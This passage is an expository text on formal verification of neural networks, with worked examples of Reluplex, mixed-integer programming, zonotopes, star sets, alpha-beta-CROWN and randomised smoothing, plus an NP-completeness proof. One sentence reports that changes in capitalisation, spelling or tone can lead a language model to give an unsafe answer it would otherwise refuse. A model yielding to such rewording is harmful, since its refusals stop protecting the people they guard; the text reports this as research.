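The output unit for "fire" turns on if either of the first two hidden units is on, and the unit for "alarm" turns on if the third is. The network then copies its outputs back to the input units, leaves the sensor readings as they are, and repeats until nothing changes. With smoke and heat but no test, the first pass turns on "fire", the second turns on "alarm", and the third changes nothing.

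We can prove that the translation is correct for every combination of inputs. Suppose a rule has p conditions that must be true, and possibly others that must be false. The weighted sum is p if all the conditions hold. If any condition fails, the sum is at most p − 1. A threshold of p − 0.5 therefore turns the unit on exactly when the rule applies. (Some programs never settle. With the single rule "a if not a", the unit for a switches on and off forever.)

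Training can break this correspondence. Suppose the first hidden unit also has a connection from a gas sensor, with weight 0 at the start. Training changes the weights to 2 for smoke, 1 for heat and 1 for gas, and the threshold to 2.5. The unit now turns on only when there is smoke together with heat, gas or both. The original rule no longer fully describes the unit, so someone has to extract a new one.

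An extracted rule is sound relative to the unit if the unit turns on whenever the rule says so, and complete if the rule covers every case in which the unit turns on:

| Candidate rule | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire if smoke and heat | yes | no, because it misses smoke with gas |
| Fire if smoke | no, because smoke alone gives 2 | yes |
| Fire if smoke and either heat or gas | yes | yes |

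Both properties concern agreement with the network, so if smoke with gas is not a fire, the last rule describes an error exactly.

The weights into this unit are soft constraints in Smolensky's sense, since smoke counts towards a fire but doesn't settle the matter alone. An exact rule still describes the unit, so soft constraints don't prevent a symbolic description. Finding such a rule is difficult partly because there can be too many cases to check. We checked eight combinations of inputs, but 30 on-or-off inputs have more than a billion. If the inputs are continuous, such as the brightness of pixels, someone has to divide them into ranges first, and the extracted rules may be wrong near the boundaries. A rule about hidden units is also readable only if those units stand for something, as they do here because we assigned their meanings.

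Garcez acknowledges another limit concerning rules with variables, such as "if x is the parent of y, and y is the parent of z, then x is the grandparent of z". To apply this rule, a network has to keep track of which person fills which place. He calls this a persisting problem. Tensor products address the same problem of fillers and roles.

### Checking a network while it learns

In 2005 three researchers at the University of Kent in England tried to verify the learning process itself. They described a small network as a set of communicating automata, machines that have a few possible states and exchange messages. Each neuron was an automaton that waited for its inputs, spent exactly five units of time computing, then sent its output and updated its weights. The network had two input neurons, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. It was learning XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two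 inputs is 1.

They checked two statements with Uppaal, a model checker, which is a program that explores the states a system can reach and tests whether a logical statement about them is true. The first was that the system never reaches a state from which it can't continue. The second was that after 5,000 units of time the network's answers would all be on the correct side of 0.5 and would stay there during further training. They could not express the second statement directly in Uppaal, so they added an automaton that moved to a state called "Fail" if an answer was wrong after the deadline, and checked whether "Fail" was reachable. Uppaal confirmed both statements.

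Repeated training runs could not have ruled out a later error. But the result is narrow: XOR has only four input patterns, and the researchers chose the deadline and the five units of time arbitrarily. They described the starting weights only as random values around 0.2 and did not say that the check covered all such values.

The researchers hoped to connect symbolic and sub-symbolic descriptions, but the symbols in their model stand for the steps of a neuron's computation, not for what a hidden neuron represents. The proof didn't require that information. It used an exact description of the units and a requirement on the output that people could state in advance.

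### Symbol-like structure in trained networks

Evidence about what training produces has changed considerably since 1988. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) concludes that systematicity and productivity no longer show that human minds are symbolic, because neural networks now have similar abilities. For example, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Training a standard network on perfectly systematic data had often failed to produce systematic behaviour. Larger models did better, as did meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks and so practises using familiar words in new combinations.

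They also describe failures in which changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone lead a language model to give an unsafe answer that it would otherwise refuse. They point out that people are unsystematic too, and that knowledge of the world interferes with judgements of logical validity in both people and language models. This is a fair defence of networks as models of the mind, but it does not help someone who needs a guarantee against errors, including those that people also make.

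Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbols describe the problem a mind or network has to solve, while the network solves it approximately by other means. They regard it as an open question how far today's networks contain symbols internally. Behaviour alone can't settle this, because different internal processes can produce the same answers.

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of one to six letters. In each network, an encoder turned the list into numbers and a decoder produced the answer from those numbers. The researchers then fitted a tensor-product formula to the encoder's output and gave the decoder the formula's numbers in place of the encoder's. If the decoder still produced the whole answer correctly, the formula had captured what the decoder needed.

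The best formula defined each letter's role by its position from both ends of the list. The tests covered four kinds of network on the three tasks, with ten training runs for each combination. Average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other. A formula that recorded only which letters were present did badly, as expected, except on a separate task of sorting letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

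Tensor products are too restrictive to fit just any encoding of lists. If the roles are positions from the left, the numbers for Q M Z, minus those for Q S, plus those for V S, must equal those for V M Z, because everything else cancels. Most ways of encoding lists would violate equations like this. A formula that used each letter's neighbours as its role also did worse than the one that used positions, although it had 729 roles rather than 21.

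The researchers next studied seven large language models, using the numbers that each model computes for the full stop at the end of a sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from these numbers. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, even when they replaced the model's numbers with those from a tensor-product formula. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar.

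On those complicated sentences, the decoder often did better with the formula's numbers than with the model's own. McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have a symbolic structure plus some noise, and that the formula removes the noise. If so, the formula describes the models only approximately. Smolensky similarly expected in 1988 that symbols would describe a network well but imperfectly.

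The separate decoder may rely on structure that the language model never uses. To address this, the researchers replaced the internal numbers of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, while it did arithmetic, logic, coding and language tasks, and they report that its behaviour was largely unchanged. They also edited the numbers for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is stronger evidence, because changing the representation changed the model's behaviour.

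These results leave room to doubt that the networks compute with symbols. The researchers chose the possible roles themselves, and they used tasks in which letters or words have clear positions. They also point out that a successful formula may contain distinctions that the network lacks. For example, a formula with positions counted from both ends would fit a network that used only positions counted from the left. The researchers explain how the networks represent information, but not how they produce or use those representations. A structured representation could feed into a process that follows no simple rule.

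### What a prover can use

A network's weights describe it completely at the level of units. Smolensky's hypothesis, even if true, doesn't make that description any less complete, and a proof about the network can start from it without first finding concepts inside the network. Proofs can sometimes also use knowledge of the network's internal mechanism, but they don't require it.

A proof about a symbolic description carries over to the network only if we know how far the two can differ on every permitted input. In the tensor-product example, suppose we had proved that the network's four numbers for "cats chase dogs" always stay within 0.1 of (3, 1, 4, −2). The numbers recovered for the subject would then be within 0.1 of (2, 1), which represents cats, and much farther from (1, 3), which represents dogs. So a rule about who is chasing whom would hold for the network as well as for the formula.

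The experiments don't provide such a bound. Recurrent networks, one of the four kinds of network, read a list one letter at a time. Across ten of these that learned to reverse lists, the best formula's lowest accuracy was 99.98%, or one failure on a test set of 5,000 lists. There are about 321 million possible lists of one to six letters, and the test doesn't measure the error on the rest. Measuring it would require comparing the formula with the encoder on all of them, which is itself a verification problem at the level of units.

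Requirements can still refer to concepts that can be defined exactly in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. In the rule for avoiding aircraft, "from the left" is a range of input values, so verification doesn't require finding a unit that represents "left". No such range of pixel values defines "red light", so a proof about photographs must use a set of images that can be defined, as proofs of local robustness do.

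## How does a verifier prove a property of a neural network?

A verifier starts from a network f with fixed weights, a set X of permitted inputs and a condition ψ on the output. It has to decide whether this statement is true:

For every x in X, f(x) satisfies ψ.

X is usually a box, which gives each input a lowest and a highest value. For local robustness, the box contains every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of a given photograph by at most a small amount. The condition ψ is usually linear. An example is that the score for "red light" is at least the score for "green light". Xu, Zhang and colleagues note in *Fast and Complete* (2020) that a verifier can merge such a condition into the network's last layer, so that the network outputs the difference between the two scores. The property then becomes f(x) ≥ 0, and the verifier can prove it by showing that the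 minimum of f over X is not negative.

### Searching for a violation

Most tools look for an input in X whose output violates ψ. The property holds exactly when no such input exists, so a search that covers all of X and finds none is a proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines a verification query this way. The answer is SAT (satisfiable) if a violating input exists and UNSAT if the property holds. Files in VNN-LIB, the standard language for these queries, also describe the counterexample rather than the desired behaviour.

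A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, because anyone can run the network on a single input. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, uses this to settle disagreements between tools. The organisers accept the answer "violated" only if the tool supplies an input that violates the property when they run the network on it (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

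### A network with two ReLUs

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

We want to prove that y ≥ −0.25 for every permitted input.

The method that needs the least computation is to propagate intervals through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y is at least 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because it combines h₁ = 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, with h₂ = 1, which requires x₁ to be 1.

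We can do better by keeping track of the inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The second ReLU is unstable, meaning that it is on for some permitted inputs and off for others. We replace it with a straight line that is never below it:

h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5

This line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range, where x₁ − x₂ is −1 or 1. Subtracting it from x₁ + x₂ gives y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5. The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, so y ≥ −0.5, which is still inconclusive.

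Next we split the problem by the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂. If x₁ − x₂ < 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression for y can be negative, so y ≥ 0 in both cases, which proves the property.

The property y ≥ 0.1 is false, because y = 0 when both inputs are 0. The earlier bounds of −1 and −0.5 could not show this, because a low bound may only reflect a crude approximation. To refute a property, a verifier has to find an input that violates it. Kaulen and colleagues report that the tool NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the property.

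*Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) describes three groups of techniques that verifiers combine: propagating sets through the network, encoding the network for a solver, and splitting the problem into cases.

### Reluplex and Marabou

Without its ReLUs, a network is a list of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, can find values that satisfy these equations and upper and lower limits on the variables, or show that there are none. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to ReLUs. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable.

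In the worked example, write z for x₁ − x₂, the input of the second ReLU. We look for y ≤ −0.25, so that ruling it out proves slightly more than we need. A run could go like this:

1. All variables start at 0. This makes y too high, so the solver raises h₂ to 0.25, which lowers y to −0.25.
2. Now h₂ is 0.25 but ReLU(z) is 0. The solver raises x₁ to 0.25, so that z is also 0.25.
3. Raising x₁ has also raised h₁, so y is back at 0. The solver raises h₂ to 0.5, and the same problem returns.

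Katz and colleagues' program tries to repair the same ReLU five times before splitting on it. After the split, each case has only linear conditions. The case z ≥ 0 requires 2x₂ ≤ −0.25, and the case z ≤ 0 requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.25. Both are impossible, so the answer is UNSAT. For the false property y ≥ 0.1, the starting values are a counterexample, so the solver returns (0, 0) without splitting.

Delaying the splits matters because each one can double the number of cases. After each split, Reluplex also recalculates the limits on other variables, which can fix more ReLUs as on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others. They tested Reluplex, the commercial linear-programming solver Gurobi, and the general-purpose logic solver Z3 on eight simple queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, allowing four hours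 per query. Reluplex answered every query within 93 seconds, while Gurobi answered three and Z3 answered none.

*Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes Marabou, a tool that began as a new implementation of Reluplex. Elsaleh and colleagues have since extended it to record the combinations of on and off ReLUs that it finds cannot lead to a violation, and to reuse these records in later queries. In the worked example, it would record that neither z ≥ 0 nor z ≤ 0 allows y ≤ −0.25. If we then ask the same question about inputs between 0 and 0.5, both records still apply and the answer is immediate. They would not apply to a search for y ≤ 0.1, because this permits outputs that the first query excluded. The researchers measured speedups of up to 1.9 times on tasks with many related queries, such as finding the largest distance at which an image's classification is still robust.

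### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode an unstable ReLU h = max(0, z), where z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, we add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give these constraints:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·δ
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ is 0, the first two lines force h to be 0 and z to be at most 0. If δ is 1, h must equal z and z can't be negative. The encoding is exact, so a general-purpose solver can find the true minimum of y, which is 0 in the worked example.

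Solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the constraints become h₂ ≤ δ and h₂ ≤ z + 1 − δ. Adding them and dividing by 2 gives h₂ ≤ 0.5z + 0.5, the same line as before, and the first answer is again −0.5. The solver then tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately, which again splits the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂.

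The limits l and u have a large effect on the running time. If we had used −100 and 100 instead of −1 and 1, the encoding would still be exact, but the first bound on y would be −50, and in a larger network the solver would have to split many more times. MIPVerify, the tool from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), first calculates interval limits, which are quick to compute, and then calculates tighter ones only where they could help.

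### Boxes, zonotopes and star sets

Abstract interpretation finds a simple shape that encloses all the values a layer can produce, then uses it to calculate a shape that encloses the next layer's values, and so on. If the final shape lies entirely within the permitted outputs, the property holds.

A box is the simplest choice and gives the interval bound of −1. A zonotope also records how values depend on each other, by writing them as sums of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. We write the inputs as x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. Then x₁ − x₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂. The unstable ReLU needs a new variable, e₃, to cover the error of the approximation:

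h₂ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25 + 0.25e₃

Substituting everything into y gives 0.75 + 0.25e₁ + 0.75e₂ − 0.25e₃, which is at least 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5. The zonotope does as well as the straight line here because it records that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs.

Splitting on x₁ ≥ x₂ cuts the square of inputs into two triangles. A star set can represent each triangle because it adds linear constraints on the variables, in this case e₁ ≥ e₂ for the first, while a zonotope can't because it is always symmetric about its centre. On the first triangle y is exactly 1 + e₂, and on the other it is 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, so y is never negative. NNV and another competition tool, nnenum, use star sets. Both can either split every unstable ReLU, which gives the exact set of outputs, or approximate some of them to save time.

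An exact analysis, such as NNV's, can also return every counterexample instead of just one. For the false property y ≥ 0.1, the counterexamples are the inputs with x₂ < 0.05 on the first triangle and those with x₁ + x₂ < 0.1 on the second. Together they cover about 5% of the square. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods that find such sets by working backwards through the layers from a set of outputs to the inputs that produce them.

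### What α and β stand for

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It works backward from the output, layer by layer, replacing each unstable ReLU with a line until it has a linear function of the inputs that is never above the network's output. Such a function is easy to minimise over a box. If the minimum isn't high enough, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part again. It returns "proved" once every part has a high enough bound.

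The slopes of the lower lines are written α. For an unstable ReLU, every line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below max(0, z), so the verifier can use any of them. The bound on y in the worked example doesn't depend on α, because y contains −h₂ and so needs only the upper line. The choice does affect the lower bound on 2h₂ − (x₁ − x₂), which equals the distance between x₁ and x₂ and so is never negative. Replacing h₂ with α(x₁ − x₂) gives the lower bound (2α − 1)(x₁ − x₂), whose minimum is −1 when α is 0 or 1 and 0, the exact value, when α is 0.5.

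Xu and colleagues choose the slopes by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. A poor choice can loosen the bound but can't make it wrong. The slopes also affect the limits calculated for ReLUs in earlier layers, so adjusting all the slopes together can give better bounds than a linear program that keeps those limits fixed.

β stands for multipliers that account for the conditions introduced by splitting. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced them because ordinary bound propagation ignores these conditions. On the branch with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the distance is exactly x₁ − x₂, but minimising this over the whole square still gives −1, as if there had been no split. On this branch, β(x₁ − x₂) is non-negative for any β ≥ 0, so subtracting it from the distance gives a valid lower bound. This leaves (1 − β)(x₁ − x₂), and β = 1 gives the correct minimum of 0.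 The verifier adjusts β by the same gradient method as α. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), β removes the need to solve a linear program for each part.

The multipliers also help to make the method complete. Suppose the network had another ReLU with the input x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. A branch in which h₂ is on and this ReLU is off requires x₁ − x₂ to be at least 0 and also below −0.5, so it contains no inputs. Xu and colleagues pointed out that a verifier that ignores the split conditions might give this empty branch a negative bound and have no ReLU left to split, so they checked such branches with a linear program. With multipliers, we can add β(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) for the new ReLU's condition and subtract β(x₁ − x₂) for h₂'s, which raises the bound by 0.5β. We can make β as large as we like, so the bound has no upper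 limit, which shows that the branch is empty.

Any order of splitting is sound, but a good order saves time. A common rule is to estimate how much splitting each ReLU would improve the bound, then split the one with the highest estimate. Verifiers can also split the range of an input, which works well when the network has few inputs.

### Removing inputs that are already proved

A bound too weak to prove a property for the whole box may still prove it for most of the box. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses such bounds to remove parts of the box that are already proved, so the verifier has a smaller region left to check.

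For example, the earlier inequality y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 already proves y ≥ −0.25 wherever 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ is at least 0.25. All the remaining inputs have x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 1/6, so we can discard the rest of the square. On this smaller box, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1/6 and 0.5, and the line above the ReLU becomes h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.125. This gives y ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.125, which is at least −0.125, so the property is proved without any split.

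Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because the new box still contains some inputs for which the verifier has already proved the property. In complete clipping, the verifier keeps the slanted boundary and uses it to tighten the limits on individual ReLUs. For example, x₁ + x₂ can reach 0.67 in the clipped box but only 0.5 within the slanted boundary. Both versions reuse inequalities that the verifier has already calculated. In one network with three hidden layers, updating the limits this way took 0.3 seconds for each part of the problem, while recalculating them from scratch took 10 seconds.

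On a set of problems about stable control, complete clipping reduced the number of parts from 142 million to 5.3 million. The total time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each part took longer. On networks that replace components of computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of parts but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping reduced the time to 1,194 seconds. Clipping was most useful on the hardest problem, which concerned a controller for a small drone. The verifier had not finished after three days without clipping, but it finished in 29 hours with complete clipping.

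### Soundness, completeness and cost

All the methods described so far are sound in exact arithmetic, but most implementations round their numbers, which can introduce errors. The methods differ in whether they are complete and in how the computation they require grows. In the table, n is the number of unstable ReLUs.

| Method | Complete? | Lower bound on y in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
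| Boxes | no | −1 | about two runs of the network |
| Zonotopes | no | −0.5 | an extra variable for each unstable ReLU |
| Linear bounds with adjustable α | no | −0.5 | repeated passes through the network |
| Exact star sets | yes | 0 | up to 2ⁿ sets |
| Reluplex and Marabou | yes | above −0.25 | up to 2ⁿ linear problems |
| Mixed-integer programming | yes | 0 | up to 2ⁿ linear programs |
| α,β-CROWN with splitting | yes | 0 | up to 2ⁿ parts, many at a time |

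The exponential worst case is expected because the problem is NP-complete. In 2017 Reluplex needed about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits to prove one property of 41 collision-avoidance networks. Much of the later progress has come from processing many cases at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit bound propagation because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, like running the network. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of parts simultaneously. On a common set of image-classification problems, Wang and colleagues found their method up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

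In practice, even a complete verifier has a time limit and returns "unknown" when it reaches that limit. The partial work may still be useful, because the lowest bound across all parts, finished or not, is a valid bound for the whole problem.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the computation needed to analyse the network's ReLUs, but it changes the classifier and gives only a statistical guarantee. Given a classifier f, we define a new classifier g. For an image x, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return after we add random noise to every pixel. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

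Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an image can move before g's answer could change. Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within this distance of x:

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If we know only p_A, we can assume the worst case, that all other answers belong to a single class. Then p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.84, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1, so the radius is about 0.5.

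The formula comes from the case where f returns "red light" on one side of a flat boundary and "green light" on the other. If noisy copies of x land on the red side with probability p_A, then x is σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the boundary. Moving x straight to the boundary makes both answers equally likely, and moving it any further changes g's answer. For any other f with the same p_A, g's answer provably cannot change over a shorter distance, so the formula holds for networks of any size or design.

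The guarantee is probabilistic because we don't know p_A exactly and have to estimate it by running f on a sample of noisy images. If f classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as "red light", we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this certifies a radius of about 1.2. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to about 1.9, even if f classifies every copy as "red light". The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sample was misleading and the certified radius is too large. If the estimate of p_A is right, the guarantee holds for every image within the radius, not just 99.9% of them.

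The guarantee also applies to g, not f. Suppose f returns "green light" for one altered photograph but "red light" for almost every noisy copy of it. Then g returns "red light", and its certificate can be correct even though f is wrong on that photograph. To get the guarantee, one has to use g in place of f. This means running f many times for each decision, and a finite number of runs still only estimates g's answer.

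Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Their smoothed classifier was correct, with a certified radius of 0.5, on 49% of test images. They wrote that no other certified defence had been shown to be feasible at that scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.5 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by half its range. If the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by only about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

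Smoothing with normal noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only round regions. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other noise distributions that certify different shapes. It also describes research on the limits of smoothing.

A certificate shows that g's prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to measure the strength of attacks on smoothed classifiers. It starts from an altered image that g misclassifies and certifies a radius around it within which g makes the same wrong prediction.

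## How hard is the problem in principle?

With n unstable ReLUs, the complete methods described so far may have to examine 2ⁿ cases. Complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could avoid this.

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Such a problem is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve all of them, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

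In 2017 Katz and colleagues published a proof that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange found and filled gaps in both halves of the proof, so the theorem still holds.

### Why the problem is in NP

Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate. But the inputs are real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, and their proof did not limit how many digits a counterexample might need.

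In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off as the certificate. Given the list, the network reduces to linear equations, and a linear program can search for a violating input in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it also has one with a moderate number of digits. They concluded that a network with a counterexample always has a short one, which also repairs the original argument.

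The same certificate shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. A network with 10 ReLUs has only 1,024 possible lists, so 1,024 linear programs are enough to answer any query, however many inputs the network has.

### Turning a logic problem into a network

The other half of the proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a set of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", each with three variables. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to each variable makes every clause true.

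We give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause a ReLU. The clause above becomes

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

If each input is 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause fails, which happens only for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. It is 0 when the clause holds.

But the inputs can also be fractions. If they are all 0.5, every clause gives ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 0, as if it were true, even in a formula that contradicts itself. So we add a penalty for each variable:

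ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

The penalty rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Let y be the sum of all the clause units and penalties. None of these terms is negative, so y is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. For c clauses and v variables, the network has one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs.

The formula with the clauses "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", "not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" and "not x₂ or x₃ or x₄" gives a network with 3 + 8 = 11 ReLUs.

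| Inputs x₁ to x₄ | Clause units | Sum of penalties | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row satisfies the formula and is also a counterexample to the property "y is always positive". In general, a verifier that decides this property also decides whether the formula is satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange's construction measures each input's distance from 0.5 instead, which changes y only by a sign and a constant.

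The gap in the original proof was in the penalty, which Katz and colleagues defined as ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε and required to lie between 0 and ε. They meant this to exclude inputs far from 0 and 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that every x between 0 and 1 meets the requirement, so setting every input to 0.5 would count as a solution to every formula. Katz and colleagues later corrected this part in a different way.

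### Proving that there is no counterexample

Deciding whether a network is safe is the complement of deciding whether a counterexample exists. Bollig shows that the safety problem is coNP-complete, so every unsafe network has a short certificate, namely a counterexample. No known type of certificate is short for every safe network. If one existed, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. The list of cases that branch and bound produces can serve as a certificate of safety, but it can be exponentially long.

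### What this means for trained networks

The problem remains hard even for very restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. They also prove it for networks in which each ReLU has a single input but other units can add values. They argue that real networks easily meet such conditions, so a polynomial-time method is unlikely to exist for any practically useful class of networks.

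This hardness result applies to classes of networks. A class is hard if it contains some hard cases, and a given trained network may not be one of them. Developers don't normally train networks to encode logic formulas, and they can train networks to be easier to verify.

The construction also needs a separate input for each variable. Suppose a network has only two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane, and 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions. Each region has one on-off pattern, so there are far fewer patterns than 2³⁰⁰. Additional layers can increase the number of patterns, but the number of ReLUs alone is a poor guide to the work required.

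In practice, a time limit often matters more than completeness. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, the time limits for a set of problems could total at most six hours, or an average of 3.6 minutes each for 100 problems. A complete verifier that ran out of time scored nothing. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so it made sense for a tool to return no answer rather than guess.

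### Limits of intervals and straight lines

Incomplete methods avoid the exponential running time by computing looser bounds. Interval bounds are loose even for the function |x|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the interval upper bound on their sum is 2, although |x| never exceeds 1.

No choice of weights fixes this. Suppose a ReLU network computes |x|, and let x range from −ε to ε, with ε small enough that a ReLU can switch only if its input is 0 at x = 0. For each unit, we measure how far its interval extends above and below the unit's value at x = 0.

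For the input x, the extensions over the whole range are the sums of those over the left and right halves. Weighted sums preserve this relationship, and so do the ReLUs, because each one passes the interval on, returns 0, or cuts off everything below 0. The output's interval must reach up to ε over each half, since |x| does, so it must reach 2ε over the whole range, which is twice the true maximum.

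Either splitting the range at 0 or replacing each ReLU with a line solves the problem in the network above. In the second case, the lines 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5 add up to 1, which is the correct bound.

Methods that approximate each ReLU with straight lines also have a limit on how tight their bounds can be, which researchers call the convex relaxation barrier. In the earlier worked example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with inputs between 0 and 1, zonotopes, linear bounds and the first step of mixed-integer programming all gave a lower bound of −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.

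They agree because each replaces the second ReLU with a convex set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. This ReLU can receive −1 and return 0, or receive 1 and return 1. A convex set that contains both input-output pairs also contains their midpoint, an input of 0 with an output of 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, that gives y = −0.5. No method that replaces each ReLU separately with a convex set can rule out this value.

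In the 3-SAT networks, the barrier removes the penalties. The tightest linear upper bound on ReLU(2x − 1) for x between 0 and 1 is x, so the relaxed penalty can be x − x = 0 for any input. When every input is 0.5, the clause units are also 0, so the lower bound on y is 0 for every formula.

If each clause has three different variables, the true minimum for an unsatisfiable formula is at least 1. Rounding each value of any input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that fails some clause. At the original input, that clause's unit is at least 1 minus the total distance that rounding moved its three variables. The penalties for those variables add up to the same total, so the unit and the penalties together are at least 1.

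The true minimum is therefore either 0 or at least 1, so a polynomial-time method that always came within 0.4 of it would solve 3-SAT. Methods that relax several ReLUs together can get past the convex barrier on particular networks, but no polynomial-time version can be this accurate on all networks unless P = NP.

### Smooth activation functions

Bollig proves that statements about ReLU networks are decidable even when they mix "for every" with "there is", as in "for every output there is an input that produces it".

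Some networks use smooth functions instead, such as the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) or the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Tarski's complete theory of the real numbers covers addition and multiplication but not the exponential function. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement that also uses the exponential, and the question is still open.

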